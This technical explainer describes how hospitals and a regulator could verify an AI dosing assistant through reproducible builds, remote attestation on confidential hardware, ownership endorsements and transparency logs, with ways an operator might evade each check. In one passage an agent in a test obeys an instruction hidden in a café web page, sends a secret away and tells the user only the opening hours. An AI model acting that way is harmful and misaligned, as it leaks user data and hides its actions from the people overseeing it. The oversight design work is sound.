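Even a successful rebuild of the model would explain little about its behavior. A reviewer can read the line in the rule-applying program's source that compares the dose with 10, but no line in the training data determines whether the model will write a 20 mg dose as two entries of 10. The hash of the weights only identifies the model. If the hospitals tested a model for six months before approving version 2, a matching hash means that the manifest still lists the model they tested.

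Protected hardware can add evidence about that model. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) proposes using TEEs to certify properties of confidential models and datasets, and Hugenroth and colleagues suggest attesting to benchmark scores. A certificate could state that the model with a given hash passed the agreed dosing tests, without requiring the operator to hand over the weights.

### Catching the halved comparison

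Whether a rebuild exposes silent change B depends on where the operator made the change.

| Where the operator halves the dose | Does a rebuild from the reviewed source expose it? | What else would |
|---|---|---|
| On the build server, during compilation | Yes, the hashes differ | An attestable build |
| In the source itself | No | A reviewer who reads that line |
| In an outside library that reads the dose | No, because every rebuilder uses the same library | A review of the library |
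| In the compiler | Only if a rebuilder uses a clean compiler | Diverse double-compiling |
| On the ward servers, after an honest build | No | Evidence from the servers themselves |

The operator can make the second and third rows easier to check by keeping the dose comparison in a small separate program that uses few libraries. Reviewers could then read all of it, which they could hardly do for the software that runs the model.

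No build check can detect the case in the last row. The operator could compile the unaltered program, let the regulator reproduce it, and run the altered one on the wards. The regulator would know which hash to expect but would still need a way to find out which program the servers had loaded.

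## Remote attestation: how a machine reports what it is running

An inspector who visits and copies a server's disk can't fully confirm premise 3, that the machine answering a ward runs the approved program and files. The operator could change the server an hour later, or connect the night staff to one that the inspector never saw.

Remote attestation replaces an on-site visit with a report that the server's processor signs. The software has to run in a trusted execution environment (TEE). For AI systems this is usually a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer with its own operating system, whose memory the rest of the machine can't read or alter. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

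### Attester, verifier and relying party

The usual vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, from the Internet Engineering Task Force. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines an attester as the party that produces evidence about itself, here the dosing server. A verifier appraises that evidence. A relying party acts on the verifier's result, as a ward's computer does when it decides whether to send a patient's notes.

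The verifier relies on an endorser, usually the chip maker, to vouch that the hardware measures and signs correctly. It also relies on a reference value provider to supply the expected measurement. In the example, that provider could be the regulator, which has rebuilt the program itself.

A ward's computer could do all the checking, but then every device would need software that understands the chip makers' formats. The regulator could run a checking service instead. In what RFC 9334 calls the background-check model, the ward's computer forwards the server's evidence to the service and gets back a verdict. In the passport model, the server obtains a signed verdict in advance and shows it to every ward. This saves work, but the verdict describes the server only at the time of issue, so it should expire quickly. Wards should not rely on a verifier that the operator runs in either model.

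### One exchange with the dosing server

Suppose that a ward's computer does its own checking before it sends any notes.

1. It sends the server a fresh random number, called a nonce. Without one, the operator could save a report from a day when the server ran the approved program, raise the limit to 20 mg, and keep showing wards the old report.
2. The hardware supplies its measurement of the loaded software. It took this measurement during start-up, hashing the first piece of software before letting it run. That piece hashed the next one, and so on up to the dosing program. Since each layer hashes its successor before starting it, a program with the halved comparison has no opportunity to misreport itself.
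3. The processor signs the measurement together with the nonce. This stops the operator from editing the measurement on its way to the ward, or from attaching a new nonce to an old measurement.
4. The ward's computer follows the certificate chain from the signing key up to the chip maker's root key. Otherwise the operator could write a report on an ordinary computer and sign it with a key of its own. The check assumes that the operator, who has physical possession of the machine, can't extract the genuine key.
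5. It compares the measurement with the one the regulator published. A genuine processor will sign a truthful report about any software, including a dosing program with a 20 mg limit, so the signature alone doesn't tell the ward that the software is the approved one.

The measurement in step 2 can cover many components because the hardware accumulates them in a register. If the register holds m and the next component has hash h, the new value is

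m′ = H(m ‖ h),

where H is the hash function. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a program that loads late can't erase its own entry. The server also sends a log of the individual hashes. The verifier recomputes the register from the log, and if the result agrees with the signed value, the log is a true list of what was added.

Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a service along these lines on a rented cloud machine. A client sends it private text, and another company supplies a private adapter, a small set of added weights that specialises a public model. Each checks the machine separately before the client sends its text or the company sends the key that decrypts its weights. The researchers started the machine three times normally and twice after tampering, once with an altered program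 that still reported its old name and once with altered start-up settings. The checks rejected both altered versions before anyone released a secret. The test was small, but it supports the claim in step 2, since the program's false name made no difference to its measurement.

The same machine failed a different check because its platform status was "OutOfDate", meaning it lacked current security updates. A strict policy would have refused it. Li and colleagues relaxed the policy for their experiments and recorded the strict rejections separately. A hospital would face the same choice if its cloud provider was slow to update, and refusing the machine might leave the ward without its assistant.

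If the measurement covers every line of the manifest, silent changes A, B and C each produce a value that the ward doesn't expect. Silent change D fails only if the night staff's own computers do the checking. Silent change E fails only if the ward's computer no longer accepts the measurement of version 1.

### Tying the report to the connection

All five steps can succeed even when a ward is connected to the wrong machine. Suppose the operator keeps one server with the agreed 10 mg limit but connects the wards to a second with a 20 mg limit. When a ward sends a nonce, the second server forwards it to the first, receives a genuine report and passes that back to the ward. The nonce is fresh, the certificates lead to the chip maker and the measurement matches, but the ward's notes go to the server with the 20 mg limit.

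The ward's connection uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts web pages, and in TLS the server has to prove that it holds the private key matching its public key. The remedy is to put that public key in the report. The protected program generates the pair itself and never lets the private key out of the TEE. A TDX report has a 64-byte field that the software can fill, and Li and colleagues put this value in it:

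d = SHA-512(Canon(p, n, K, s, ρ, w, H(L))).

Canon is a canonical encoding, n is the nonce, K is the server's public key and H(L) is the hash of the start-up log. The other terms identify the protocol (p), the session (s), the role of the party checking (ρ) and the program (w). The ward's computer recalculates d from its own nonce and the key it sees on its own connection. If the dishonest server uses its own key, the two values differ and the ward sends nothing. If it presents the honest server's key, it can't complete the handshake without the matching private key. It could still relay the encrypted traffic without reading it, but then the honest server would be answering.

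A certificate key may stay in use for months. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead ties the report to a value that lasts for one connection. In a full TLS 1.3 handshake, the server picks a new secret number y and sends Y = gʸ, from which both sides derive their encryption keys. The prototype, TLSLatch, puts a hash of Y in the report, along with a label for the server's role and the mathematical group in use, so a report made for one connection fails on every other. TLSLatch attests to a value of Y only if it belongs to a connection that the protected machine is currently handling. Without that rule, the dishonest server could submit its own Y and get a valid report for it.

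Details like this are easy to get wrong. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), a draft by the researchers who disclosed the weakness, describes how a client could accept a report from a different machine when the report was sent inside the connection's opening handshake. Even a sound binding covers the connection as a whole and gives the ward no lasting evidence about any single answer.

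### Joining the GPU's report to the processor's

The language model in the dosing assistant runs on a GPU, which has its own memory. An operator who controlled an unprotected GPU could read the patient's notes there, or alter the weights after the processor had checked them.

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode and can attest to it. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) describes the procedure for the Hopper generation. Software inside the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU signs its report with a key it generated at start-up. A permanent key inside the device has signed that start-up key, and certificates link the permanent key to NVIDIA. The software verifies this chain and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then downloads the expected measurements for the GPU's driver and firmware versions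 and compares them one by one with those in the report.

Passing attestation shows that the GPU is genuine, in confidential mode and running the firmware NVIDIA expects, but it doesn't identify the model on the GPU. The GPU and the protected virtual machine also agree on a shared key and encrypt the traffic between them, because the operator controls the link.

ENCLAVEX combines the GPU's report with the processor's by sending both to a checking service that runs in its own TEE. If both reports satisfy the user's policy, the service lets the virtual machine sign a measurement of the AI application. The service releases the decryption keys only after checking that measurement too.

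*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) puts the GPU check inside the measured software, which won't start the model server until the GPU has passed. A user who has verified the processor's report can then infer that the GPU passed as well. RFC 9334 calls such a machine a composite device and its processor side the lead attester, which can also act as a verifier for the other parts. This is much simpler for a ward's computer, which has only one report to check. However, the hospital no longer decides which GPU firmware to accept. To reject a version that the measured software still allowed, it would have to ask for the GPU's report too.

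### Covering weights that load after start-up

Model weights are awkward to include in a start-up measurement. CORDE, the system Shiina and colleagues built, runs Qwen3-32B, whose roughly 32 billion weights take up more than 60 gigabytes at two bytes each. The machine downloads them separately from its software.

CORDE covers the model files indirectly. The software image contains the expected model revision and the hash of every model file. At start-up, a loader compares the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration with these hashes, and it lets the model server load them only if they all match. If the operator edits the list of hashes or removes the check from the loader, the image changes, and so does the attested configuration. That configuration also fixes the start-up commands and the storage the software can reach, so the operator cannot start an unchanged image with an option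 that skips the check.

The dosing assistant could use the same method for the large items in its manifest. The operator could keep the weights on any disk, and a ward would still need to check only one measurement. Attestation still depends on the reviewers and rebuilders of premise 2, and CORDE leaves that work to users who read published source code or to a trusted third party.

The loader has to use the same bytes that it checked. Suppose it verifies the hash of the weights on disk, then gives the file's location to the model software, which opens the file again. An operator who controls the disk could swap the file between the two reads. Li and colleagues avoid the second read by building the model directly from the verified bytes in memory. They compared this with reading the file twice, using storage they could alter, and their method protected against the swap. A read-only image also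 prevents the problem, because nobody can replace the file.

The right weights can be loaded and still have no effect. An adapter's contribution to the model's calculations is multiplied by a scale factor. At a scale of zero, the model behaves as though the adapter were missing, even though every hash matches. Li and colleagues therefore fixed the scale in the approved software and provided no command to change it. In the dosing assistant, the operator could load the approved filter for children's doses but leave it switched off, so the measurement must also cover the switch.

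### What confidential GPUs cost

An operator might resist these measures if they made the service much slower. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work with and without confidential computing on one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. With well-configured software, confidential computing reduced the output of MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, by about 1.5 per cent on four GPUs and 3 per cent on eight.

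Standard software did much worse. On a single GPU, a smaller model lost 34 to 39 per cent. Normally the GPU can work on the next token (a word or part of a word) while the previous token is still being copied to the processor. In confidential mode, the copy passes through an encrypted buffer and the GPU waits for it to finish. With a patched version that moved the copying to a separate thread, another model lost around 1 per cent or less in most single-GPU tests.

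When several GPUs share a model, the loss also depends on the length of the answer, because the GPUs exchange most of their encrypted data while reading the prompt. On eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4 per cent for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1 per cent for answers of 2,048. A dosing recommendation is short, so a hospital whose model needs eight GPUs would probably see a loss closer to 14.4 per cent. For training on eight GPUs, the loss was about 10 to 13 per cent.

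Employees of Confidential.ai wrote the benchmark. The company presumably benefits from low figures, but they publish the unfavourable results too. They didn't measure how long attestation or start-up takes. Schambach and colleagues found much larger losses on an H200, an older GPU, with a model of 8 billion weights. Throughput fell by 63 per cent when the GPU handled one request at a time and by 35 per cent when it handled 64 together. The GPU, the model and the serving software all differed from those in the Blackwell tests, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the newer hardware. ENCLAVEX's own extra checks added nothing measurable.

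### Changing the rules after start-up

A measurement describes software when it loads. The nonce proves that the processor signed the report today, but the measurements in the report may have been taken at a start-up six weeks ago. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine's state can also change immediately after it produces its evidence. If the operator can alter the dosing server while it runs, every later report will still show the approved measurement.

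For example, Schambach and colleagues note that Kubernetes, which many cloud services use to manage their software, lets an administrator enter a running confidential virtual machine with full privileges using an ordinary command. On the dosing server, an administrator could change the limit from 10 to 20 without restarting anything. In response, ENCLAVEX measures the application separately, gives decryption keys only to the application, and disables the functions that copy its memory. These steps mainly protect secrets. Li and colleagues remove more of the ways to interfere with a running machine. Their image is read-only, has no interactive console or cloud management agent, and restricts loading new system modules and tracing running programs.

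The operator may be able to change what the system does without entering the attested server. Suppose that server contains only the model, and an ordinary web server adds the system prompt to each request. By changing the prompt on the web server, the operator can tell the model to write 20 mg as two entries of 10 mg. The attested server will apply the new prompt, and its measurement will stay the same. As with a limit read from a web page, the remedy is for the measured software to hold the hash of the agreed prompt and reject any other prompt. A command that lets an administrator set the dose limit would also allow a change that the measurement doesn't show. Only someone who reads the source code can tell whether the program has such a command.

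If the rules have to change while the program runs, it could accept only rule files that all three parties have signed. A ward's computer could then confirm from the measurement that the program enforces this requirement, but not whether the limit is 10 or 20, since version 1 also carries all three signatures. TDX allows software to add entries to some of its measurement registers after start-up, so the program could record the hash of each new rule file before applying it, and the next report would show the change. But an intruder who had taken control of the program through a bug could apply a new rule file without recording it, and the report would look normal.

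CORDE uses a record of this kind for data instead of rules. Before user data can leave the protected machine, the software must record its exact contents, its recipient and the reason for sending it in a log that the user can read. In one test, an agent holding a secret was asked for a café's opening hours, and the café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent obeyed and told the user only the opening hours. The software still matched its measurement, but the user could find the outgoing request, including the secret, in the log.

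In a test of 723 tasks, this recording added 0.44 per cent to the average time per task, and all 13,402 requests that reached the outside services matched an entry in the log. The designers say these tests aren't a formal proof. An automatic checker examines much of the agent's code for ways around the log, but users still have to trust the model server and several other components. A dosing program built this way could log each change to its limit before applying it. The hospitals would still need someone to confirm that the measured program has no way to change the limit without writing an entry.

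## Whether attestation holds when the operator owns the hardware

A ward's computer accepts a report because a genuine chip signed it. That signature is good evidence only if the operator can't get at the signing key inside the chip. An operator that owns the dosing server can keep it in a locked room where nobody else is watching.

### Whom the chip makers had in mind

The usual customer for a confidential virtual machine is a company that rents a server and doesn't want the cloud provider's software or administrators to see its data. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes how this shaped the designs of Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. Both assume an attacker who controls all software on the host, and both encrypt memory, which also protects against someone who only copies the contents of the memory chips. The designs explicitly exclude an attacker who tampers with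 the hardware while it runs.

Intel and AMD are open about the limits of their protection against physical attacks. When researchers reported attacks that relied on physical access to servers with SGX, Intel's older TEE technology, Intel replied that such attacks were outside the protection its memory encryption offers, as it had explained in 2021. It advised anyone relying on a machine to check its physical security. Intel maintained this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), after researchers had extended the attacks to newer processors. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. However, AMD sometimes goes beyond its stated scope. According to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it released fixes in December 2025 for another weakness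 that required physical access.

NVIDIA warns in its H100 GPU release notes that a sophisticated attacker with physical access might capture encrypted data and try to break the encryption. NVIDIA also says that its confidential mode for several GPUs requires a processor with SEV-SNP or TDX, so such a server is also subject to the attacks that the processor's protections exclude.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), a performance study, defines a TEE as preventing unauthorised access "even from the operating system or the physical hardware owner". A hospital that relied on this definition would think the operator was locked out, but Intel and AMD don't promise protection against an owner who tampers with the hardware.

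### What a forged report would do to the ward's checks

Research published in 2025 showed that physical access to a server can let someone forge attestation reports. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that a robust fix would require new processor hardware, so waiting for one is unrealistic for now.

A forged report would pass all five steps of the ward's exchange with the dosing server. It could contain the fresh nonce, the key of the ward's own connection and the approved measurement, and its certificates would lead to the chip maker's root key. The ward would not detect silent changes A, B or C.

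Tampering with one machine could be enough to defeat attestation, because a verifier accepts the approved measurement from any genuine processor. Rezabek and colleagues point out that an attestation report doesn't include the machine's location. The chip maker can revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only after someone tells it about the theft, which the operator has no reason to do. Every earlier report signed with that key would also become doubtful.

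Attestation still catches changes made without tampering with the hardware, such as an employee's edit to the rule file. From what xAI has explained, the unauthorised Grok edits of 2025 were of this kind. An operator caught forging attestation reports would also find it hard to call the forgery an accident.

### What ownership endorsements certify

Four schemes add the missing information by linking a report to the organisation that holds the machine.

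AMD's version is a signing key bound to a cloud provider. An AMD chip normally signs reports with a key derived from its own secret. A provider registered with AMD can instead request a key for a particular machine, which AMD derives from a seed it keeps for that provider. A report signed with such a key is evidence that the machine belongs to the provider. Sakurai reads AMD's documentation as limiting the scheme to cloud providers and counts this as a drawback. This restriction is useful to the hospitals, since an operator with only its own server room presumably couldn't get such a key.

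Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are signed statements that a particular machine, listed by its identifier, belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out the format. The verifier compares the identifier in the endorsement with the one in the attestation evidence, and if they match, it adds the owner's name to its findings. Owners, cloud providers or managers of server fleets sign these statements, not Intel. According to the draft, an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. The signer and the owner may be different organisations, so a ward that cares about the difference has to check both names.

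An endorsement can be out of date while it is still valid. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, although the draft recommends shorter periods, and there is no built-in way to revoke a single one. If a cloud provider sold a server to the dosing operator after one year, the old endorsement could still name the provider for another four. The draft recommends resetting the machine when its owner changes, which gives it a new identifier.

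Data Center Execution Assurance, a scheme by Rezabek and colleagues, adds evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a security component, separate from the TEE, that records what a machine loaded at start-up. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM, and the verifier checks that the TPM's records agree with the measurements in the TEE's report. A match is evidence that the program runs on a machine in that provider's data centre. Rezabek and colleagues prove, within a formal model, that an attacker can't pass the check by combining reports from different machines. They built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. The scheme doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP, which can't record measurements after start-up in the way the protocol needs. If someone broke the link to the TPM, the verifier would still have the TEE's ordinary guarantee.

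TEE Anchor, from the Japanese company Acompany, does not need a TPM. An organisation records the unique identifier of each of its processors and uses its own key to sign a certificate for each one. The verifier performs ordinary attestation, then checks that the identifier in the evidence matches a certificate. Even a forged report from another machine fails, because the chip maker's certificate ties each signing key to the chip it came from. The organisation can revoke a certificate itself when it sells or loses a machine.

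In Sakurai's tests, TEE Anchor added about 5.2 milliseconds (36 per cent) to a local check of a TDX report and 5.5 milliseconds (4.5 per cent) to an SGX check that used a remote service. Both delays are negligible for a ward. By comparison, Rezabek and colleagues found that obtaining a TPM's report takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. TEE Anchor also covers AMD and Arm, though Sakurai could test the Arm version only in emulation because no production hardware existed.

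### When the operator signs for its own machines

Suppose a fraudster sets up a server that poses as the dosing service and answers with forged reports. The ward finds that the operator's endorsement doesn't cover the processor's identifier, so it sends nothing. Sakurai designed TEE Anchor for attackers like this, who have their own machine but can't physically access the organisation's. The paper excludes attackers who can, and makes the organisation responsible for guarding its machines.

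In the dosing example, the operator guards the machines and is also the party under suspicion. It can tamper with a server and then sign a certificate that accurately identifies the server as its own. If the identifier matches, the ward has confirmed only that the server is somewhere the operator can reach it. The operator also decides whether to revoke the certificate.

The same mathematics works better if an independent custodian signs. A cloud provider could certify the machines in its own buildings, or the regulator could certify machines it has inspected. The ward would then add a sixth step to the exchange, in which it rejects any processor the custodian hasn't certified. This would also help against silent change D, because a second server for the night staff in the operator's own building would have an identifier that isn't on the custodian's list.

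The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes close to this. Several independent organisations jointly keep a registry that links processors to physical locations. According to Sakurai, registering a machine requires demanding measures, such as having members witness it in person, and a majority must approve each addition. Sakurai presents this as a burden that TEE Anchor avoids. Hospitals that distrust the operator have reason to want these checks, because a certificate the operator signs itself can't replace a witness.

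A server's owner and its custodian can also be different parties. The operator might own servers in another company's data centre and hold a key to the cage around them. An endorsement naming the owner would be accurate, but the hospitals need to know who can open the machines.

### Hosting by an independent cloud

An operator that rents its machines and has no access to the building needs an accomplice at the cloud provider to forge an attestation report. Rezabek and colleagues treat the provider as disinterested, because it would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own machines.

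The argument that a provider has too much to lose by cheating depends on the chance of discovery. A provider that expects to lose L if caught, with probability p, is deterred when p × L exceeds its gain. If L is a billion dollars and p is one in a thousand, the expected loss is a million dollars, and an operator might offer the provider more than that. A forged report looks the same as a genuine one, so p may well be low. A technician considering a bribe also weighs their own job, not the company's reputation.

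Some cloud providers have an interest in the AI systems they host. Google runs a cloud and makes its own AI models, so if the dosing assistant were a Google product on Google's cloud, the operator and the host would be the same company. Hosting also gives the cloud's staff physical access to the machines that process patients' notes, so the hospitals have to trust those staff.

### Reports from two chip makers

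Confidential AI servers often already use chips from two makers. Intel and NVIDIA, for example, offer a joint service that checks the processor's report and the GPU's together. But each report covers a different part of the server, so both makers must be honest for the check to be reliable. A verifier that was 95 per cent sure of each maker would be about 90 per cent sure of both.

Using two chip makers adds safety only when both makers' chips attest to the same program. The operator could run one copy of the rule-applying program on an Intel machine and another on an AMD machine, and the ward's computer could require a pharmacist whenever either copy indicated that one was needed. A false report from one maker's chip would then not be enough to bypass the rules. If each maker's attestation again has a 95 per cent chance of being sound and failures are independent, the chance that at least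 one is sound would be 99.75 per cent.

The failures aren't independent if both machines are in the operator's room, since both makers exclude physical tampering from their threat models. Running the program on both machines also doesn't address silent change C. A model with an altered prompt could send two entries of 10 mg to both copies, and both would approve them.

### Inspecting and sealing the servers

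An operator may have good reasons to keep its own servers, in which case the regulator could inspect each machine, seal its case, and certify its processor's identifier. A seal works only if someone examines it, and repairs add expense because a witness must attend whenever a technician replaces a part.

Checking a random sample of servers takes less work than checking them all, but it can easily miss tampering. If the operator has tampered with one server out of 100 and the inspector examines ten each month, the inspector has a 10 per cent chance of finding it in any month and about a 72 per cent chance over a year. These figures assume that the tampering leaves a trace that is still visible when the inspector arrives. If there are few servers, the regulator should examine all of them, or have the dosing program run only on two or three that it can watch continuously.

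### Tamper-evident chips for international agreements

Verifying agreements on AI between rival states is a harder version of the problem, because the operator may be a government with a large intelligence service. One proposal is to enclose each AI chip and its monitoring circuits in a casing that shows any attempt to open it. An inspector still has to visit to check the casing.

Both states would also have to trust whoever designed and manufactured the chip. Arms-control researchers have worked for decades on electronics that two nuclear powers could both trust, with little success beyond very simple devices. Some researchers therefore prefer that each side build its own simple equipment and compare the results, or prefer checks that need no trusted chip.

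### Who must collude

The table shows the smallest groups that could get a false report past a ward. In the last four rows, the ward accepts only machines certified by the independent party named in that row.

| Arrangement | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|
| Operator's own servers, with its own endorsement | The operator alone |
| Operator's own servers, with reports from two chip makers | The operator alone |
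| Servers at an independent cloud | The operator and someone at the cloud with access to the machines, or the operator and the chip maker |
| Operator's own servers, inspected and sealed | The operator and the inspector, or the operator and the chip maker, or the operator alone if it can open a seal unnoticed |
| Tamper-evident chips, inspected regularly | The same groups as for sealed servers |
| Two independent clouds with different makers' chips, both of which must approve a dose | The operator and two accomplices, one for each machine |

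The chip maker appears in so many rows because it holds the root key. It could certify a signing key that exists outside any chip and give it the identifier of a machine in an honest cloud, and the custodian's certificate would still match. A chip maker is unlikely to risk its whole business over a hospital's painkiller limit, but two states that distrust each other would take the danger seriously, since a government might order a chip maker in its own country to help.

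## Transparency logs: a public record of every version

When a ward's computer checks the dosing server, it compares the server's measurement with one the regulator has published. If the regulator publishes its list of measurements on an ordinary web page, whoever controls the page can show the hospitals one list and an auditor another, or delete an entry after an accident. Premise 4, that everyone sees the same record of versions, would then depend on that person's honesty.

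A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but can't alter or shorten without the change being detectable. The design comes from the web, where it solved a similar problem with certificates.

### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

Browsers trust dozens of certificate authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any website. In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, began issuing hundreds of false certificates. Someone used a false certificate for Google's sites to intercept the email of people in Iran. DigiNotar's signature on it was valid, so most browsers accepted it. Google learned of the certificate only in late August, after a user in Iran reported a browser warning.

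Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes an experimental revision. A certificate authority submits a new certificate to a log and gets back a signed timestamp as evidence of the submission. Anyone with the timestamp can later ask the log for proof that it contains the certificate.

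The major browsers now reject certificates without such evidence. Firefox requires timestamps from two different log operators for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and three timestamps for a longer one. An intruder like DigiNotar's would have to log the false certificate publicly, or browsers would reject it. Google can search the logs for its own name, find the false certificate and have the authority revoke it. The log doesn't prevent anyone from issuing a false certificate.

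### A dosing log with seven entries

Laurie and colleagues point out that the same mechanism could record any kind of data. Suppose that the dosing operator logs each version's manifest, and that ward computers refuse any server whose manifest isn't in the log. RFC 9162 works through a tree with seven entries, d0 to d6, which could stand for these versions:

| Entry | What the manifest describes |
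|---|---|
| d0 | Version 1, with the 20 mg limit |
| d1 | Version 1, with a security fix to the software that runs the model |
| d2 | Version 2, with the 10 mg limit |
| d3 | Version 2, with the weights rounded to 8 bits |
| d4 | The same, with a new system prompt |
| d5 | The same, with a revised rule-applying program |
| d6 | The same, with the limit raised to 20 mg |

All three parties agreed to the entries up to d5. The operator added d6 on its own, because the wards would have rejected a server with an unlogged manifest.

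The log summarises the list in a single hash using a Merkle tree, the same kind of structure that lets a hospital check one line of a manifest. The hash of the first entry, d0, is a = H(0x00 ‖ d0), where H is the hash function and 0x00 is a single zero byte. The log then combines neighbouring hashes, so a and the second entry's hash, b, give g = H(0x01 ‖ a ‖ b), and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. When the number of entries isn't a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two below it. With seven entries, four go to the left and three to the right.

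```
              root
            /      \
          k          l
        /   \      /   \
       g     h    i     j
      / \   / \  / \    |
     a   b c   d e  f   |
     |   | |   | |  |   |
    d0  d1 d2 d3 d4 d5  d6
```

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish entries from inner nodes. Without them, the operator could join g and h into one string and present it as an eighth manifest. Its hash would be k, so it would appear to belong to the tree, although nobody reading the log would have seen it.

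The log operator signs the root together with the number of entries, producing a signed snapshot called a checkpoint. The proofs that follow are only as trustworthy as the checkpoint the verifier holds.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose that a ward's computer connects to a server running the manifest in d3. The server sends the manifest, the checkpoint and an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes c, g and l. The computer does the rest:

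1. It hashes the manifest to get d = H(0x00 ‖ d3).
2. It combines this with c to get h = H(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d).
3. It combines g with the result to get k = H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ h).
4. It computes H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ l) and compares this with the root in the checkpoint.

To fake a proof for a manifest that isn't in the tree, the operator would have to find hashes that lead to the same root, which is as hard as breaking the hash function. The ward's computer never receives the other six manifests and doesn't need to contact the log.

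For a million entries, the proof contains about 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes about 640 bytes, while sending the hashes of all the entries would take 32 megabytes.

### Proving that the log has only grown

The regulator needs a different proof. It saved a checkpoint when version 2 took effect and the log had three entries. Now the log has seven, and the regulator wants to know whether the first three are still the same.

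With three entries, the root was H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ c), since two entries were on the left and one on the right. The consistency proof from three entries to seven is c, d, g and l. The regulator first hashes g and c together and checks that the result equals the root it saved. Then it computes h from c and d, k from g and h, and the new root from k and l. Finally, it compares that root with the one in the new checkpoint.

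Suppose the operator had later changed d2 to make it look as if version 2 had always allowed 20 mg. The hash c would be different. If the operator sent the new c, the regulator could not reproduce the old root, and if it sent the old c, the regulator could not reproduce the new root.

According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof contains at most one more hash than the number of levels in the tree. For a log with a million entries, that is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

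### Log operators, monitors, witnesses and clients

In Certificate Transparency, the authorities that issue certificates and the companies that run logs are mostly separate. Newer transparency logs often combine the two jobs. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, gives the Go Checksum Database as an example. Google runs it for the Go programming language and records the name, version and hash of every code package that its download service has seen. A programmer's computer checks an inclusion proof before using a package.

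The dosing operator could run its own log in the same way, even though it is the party under suspicion, because the design depends on other people doing their jobs.

A client, here the ward's computer, accepts a version only if it comes with a valid inclusion proof. A monitor reads every entry and judges whether it should be there. The regulator is the obvious monitor, but a hospital association or a journalist could also serve. Independent services monitor the Go database's log and email developers when a new version of their package appears. Valsorda compares an unmonitored log to a signature that nobody verifies.

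A witness has a narrower job. It keeps the latest checkpoint it has seen from a log, and when the log operator sends a new one with a consistency proof, it checks the proof and adds its signature. It doesn't read the entries, so a witness to a log of device software couldn't tell whether the software was legitimate, as Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains. Likewise, a witness to the dosing log would sign a checkpoint that included d6 as readily as any other. This takes so little work that one witness can serve thousands of logs.

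### What to put in an entry

If an entry contained only the manifest's root hash, the regulator could see that something had changed, but not what. The dosing log should therefore contain all eight lines of each manifest, and the operator should make the files those lines refer to available to monitors.

Valsorda built a service that looks up people's encryption keys by email address, then added a transparency log so that he couldn't hand out a false key unnoticed. Nobody can delete a log entry, so he logs a hash of each key instead of the key itself, in case someone disguises an offensive message as a key. The dosing log could have a worse problem if an employee named a patient in a note explaining a change. The operator could log a hash of the note and store the text where it can still delete it.

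The drawback is that monitors depend on the operator to keep the originals. Valsorda warns that losing a key would look the same as refusing to show a malicious one. The dosing assistant's private prompt has the same problem, because the log would hold only a commitment to it. If the operator lost the random value used to make that commitment, the regulator couldn't tell whether the loss was accidental or a cover-up.

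Hospitals might also want their own settings without revealing publicly that they use the assistant. Anyone could guess a hospital's name from a plain hash of it, just as they could guess a secret dose limit from its hash. Valsorda uses a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check with a proof. The operator could give each hospital the proofs for its own entries and give the regulator all the proofs.

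### Split views

Both proofs assume that everyone has the same checkpoint, but a dishonest log operator could sign two. The operator could show the wards a list ending in d6, with the 20 mg limit, and show the regulator a list whose seventh entry is a harmless security fix. Each list would have its own root and valid proofs. RFC 9162 leaves this problem, called a split view, unsolved, so it advises treating each log as a trusted third party.

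The wards and the regulator could uncover the trick by comparing checkpoints, because two signed checkpoints that each have seven entries but different roots prove cheating. But somebody has to compare them, and an attacker who controls a ward's network connection could block the comparison.

Witnesses make the comparison in advance. Once a witness has signed the checkpoint that includes d6, it won't sign one with a different seventh entry, because no consistency proof can connect the two checkpoints. If the ward's computer and the regulator accept only checkpoints signed by enough witnesses, the operator can't show them different lists without help from a dishonest witness.

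How many signatures are enough depends on how many witnesses there are. Let N be the number of witnesses, and suppose that clients require q signatures and monitors require m. Any group of q and any group of m must have at least

q + m − N

witnesses in common. An honest witness won't sign both versions, so a split view works only if every witness in the overlap is dishonest. With three witnesses, and two signatures required on each side, the overlap is at least one. Valsorda gives the example of ten witnesses and clients that require only three signatures. Monitors then have to see at least eight signatures, since with seven the overlap could be zero and the operator could deceive everyone without corrupting a single witness.

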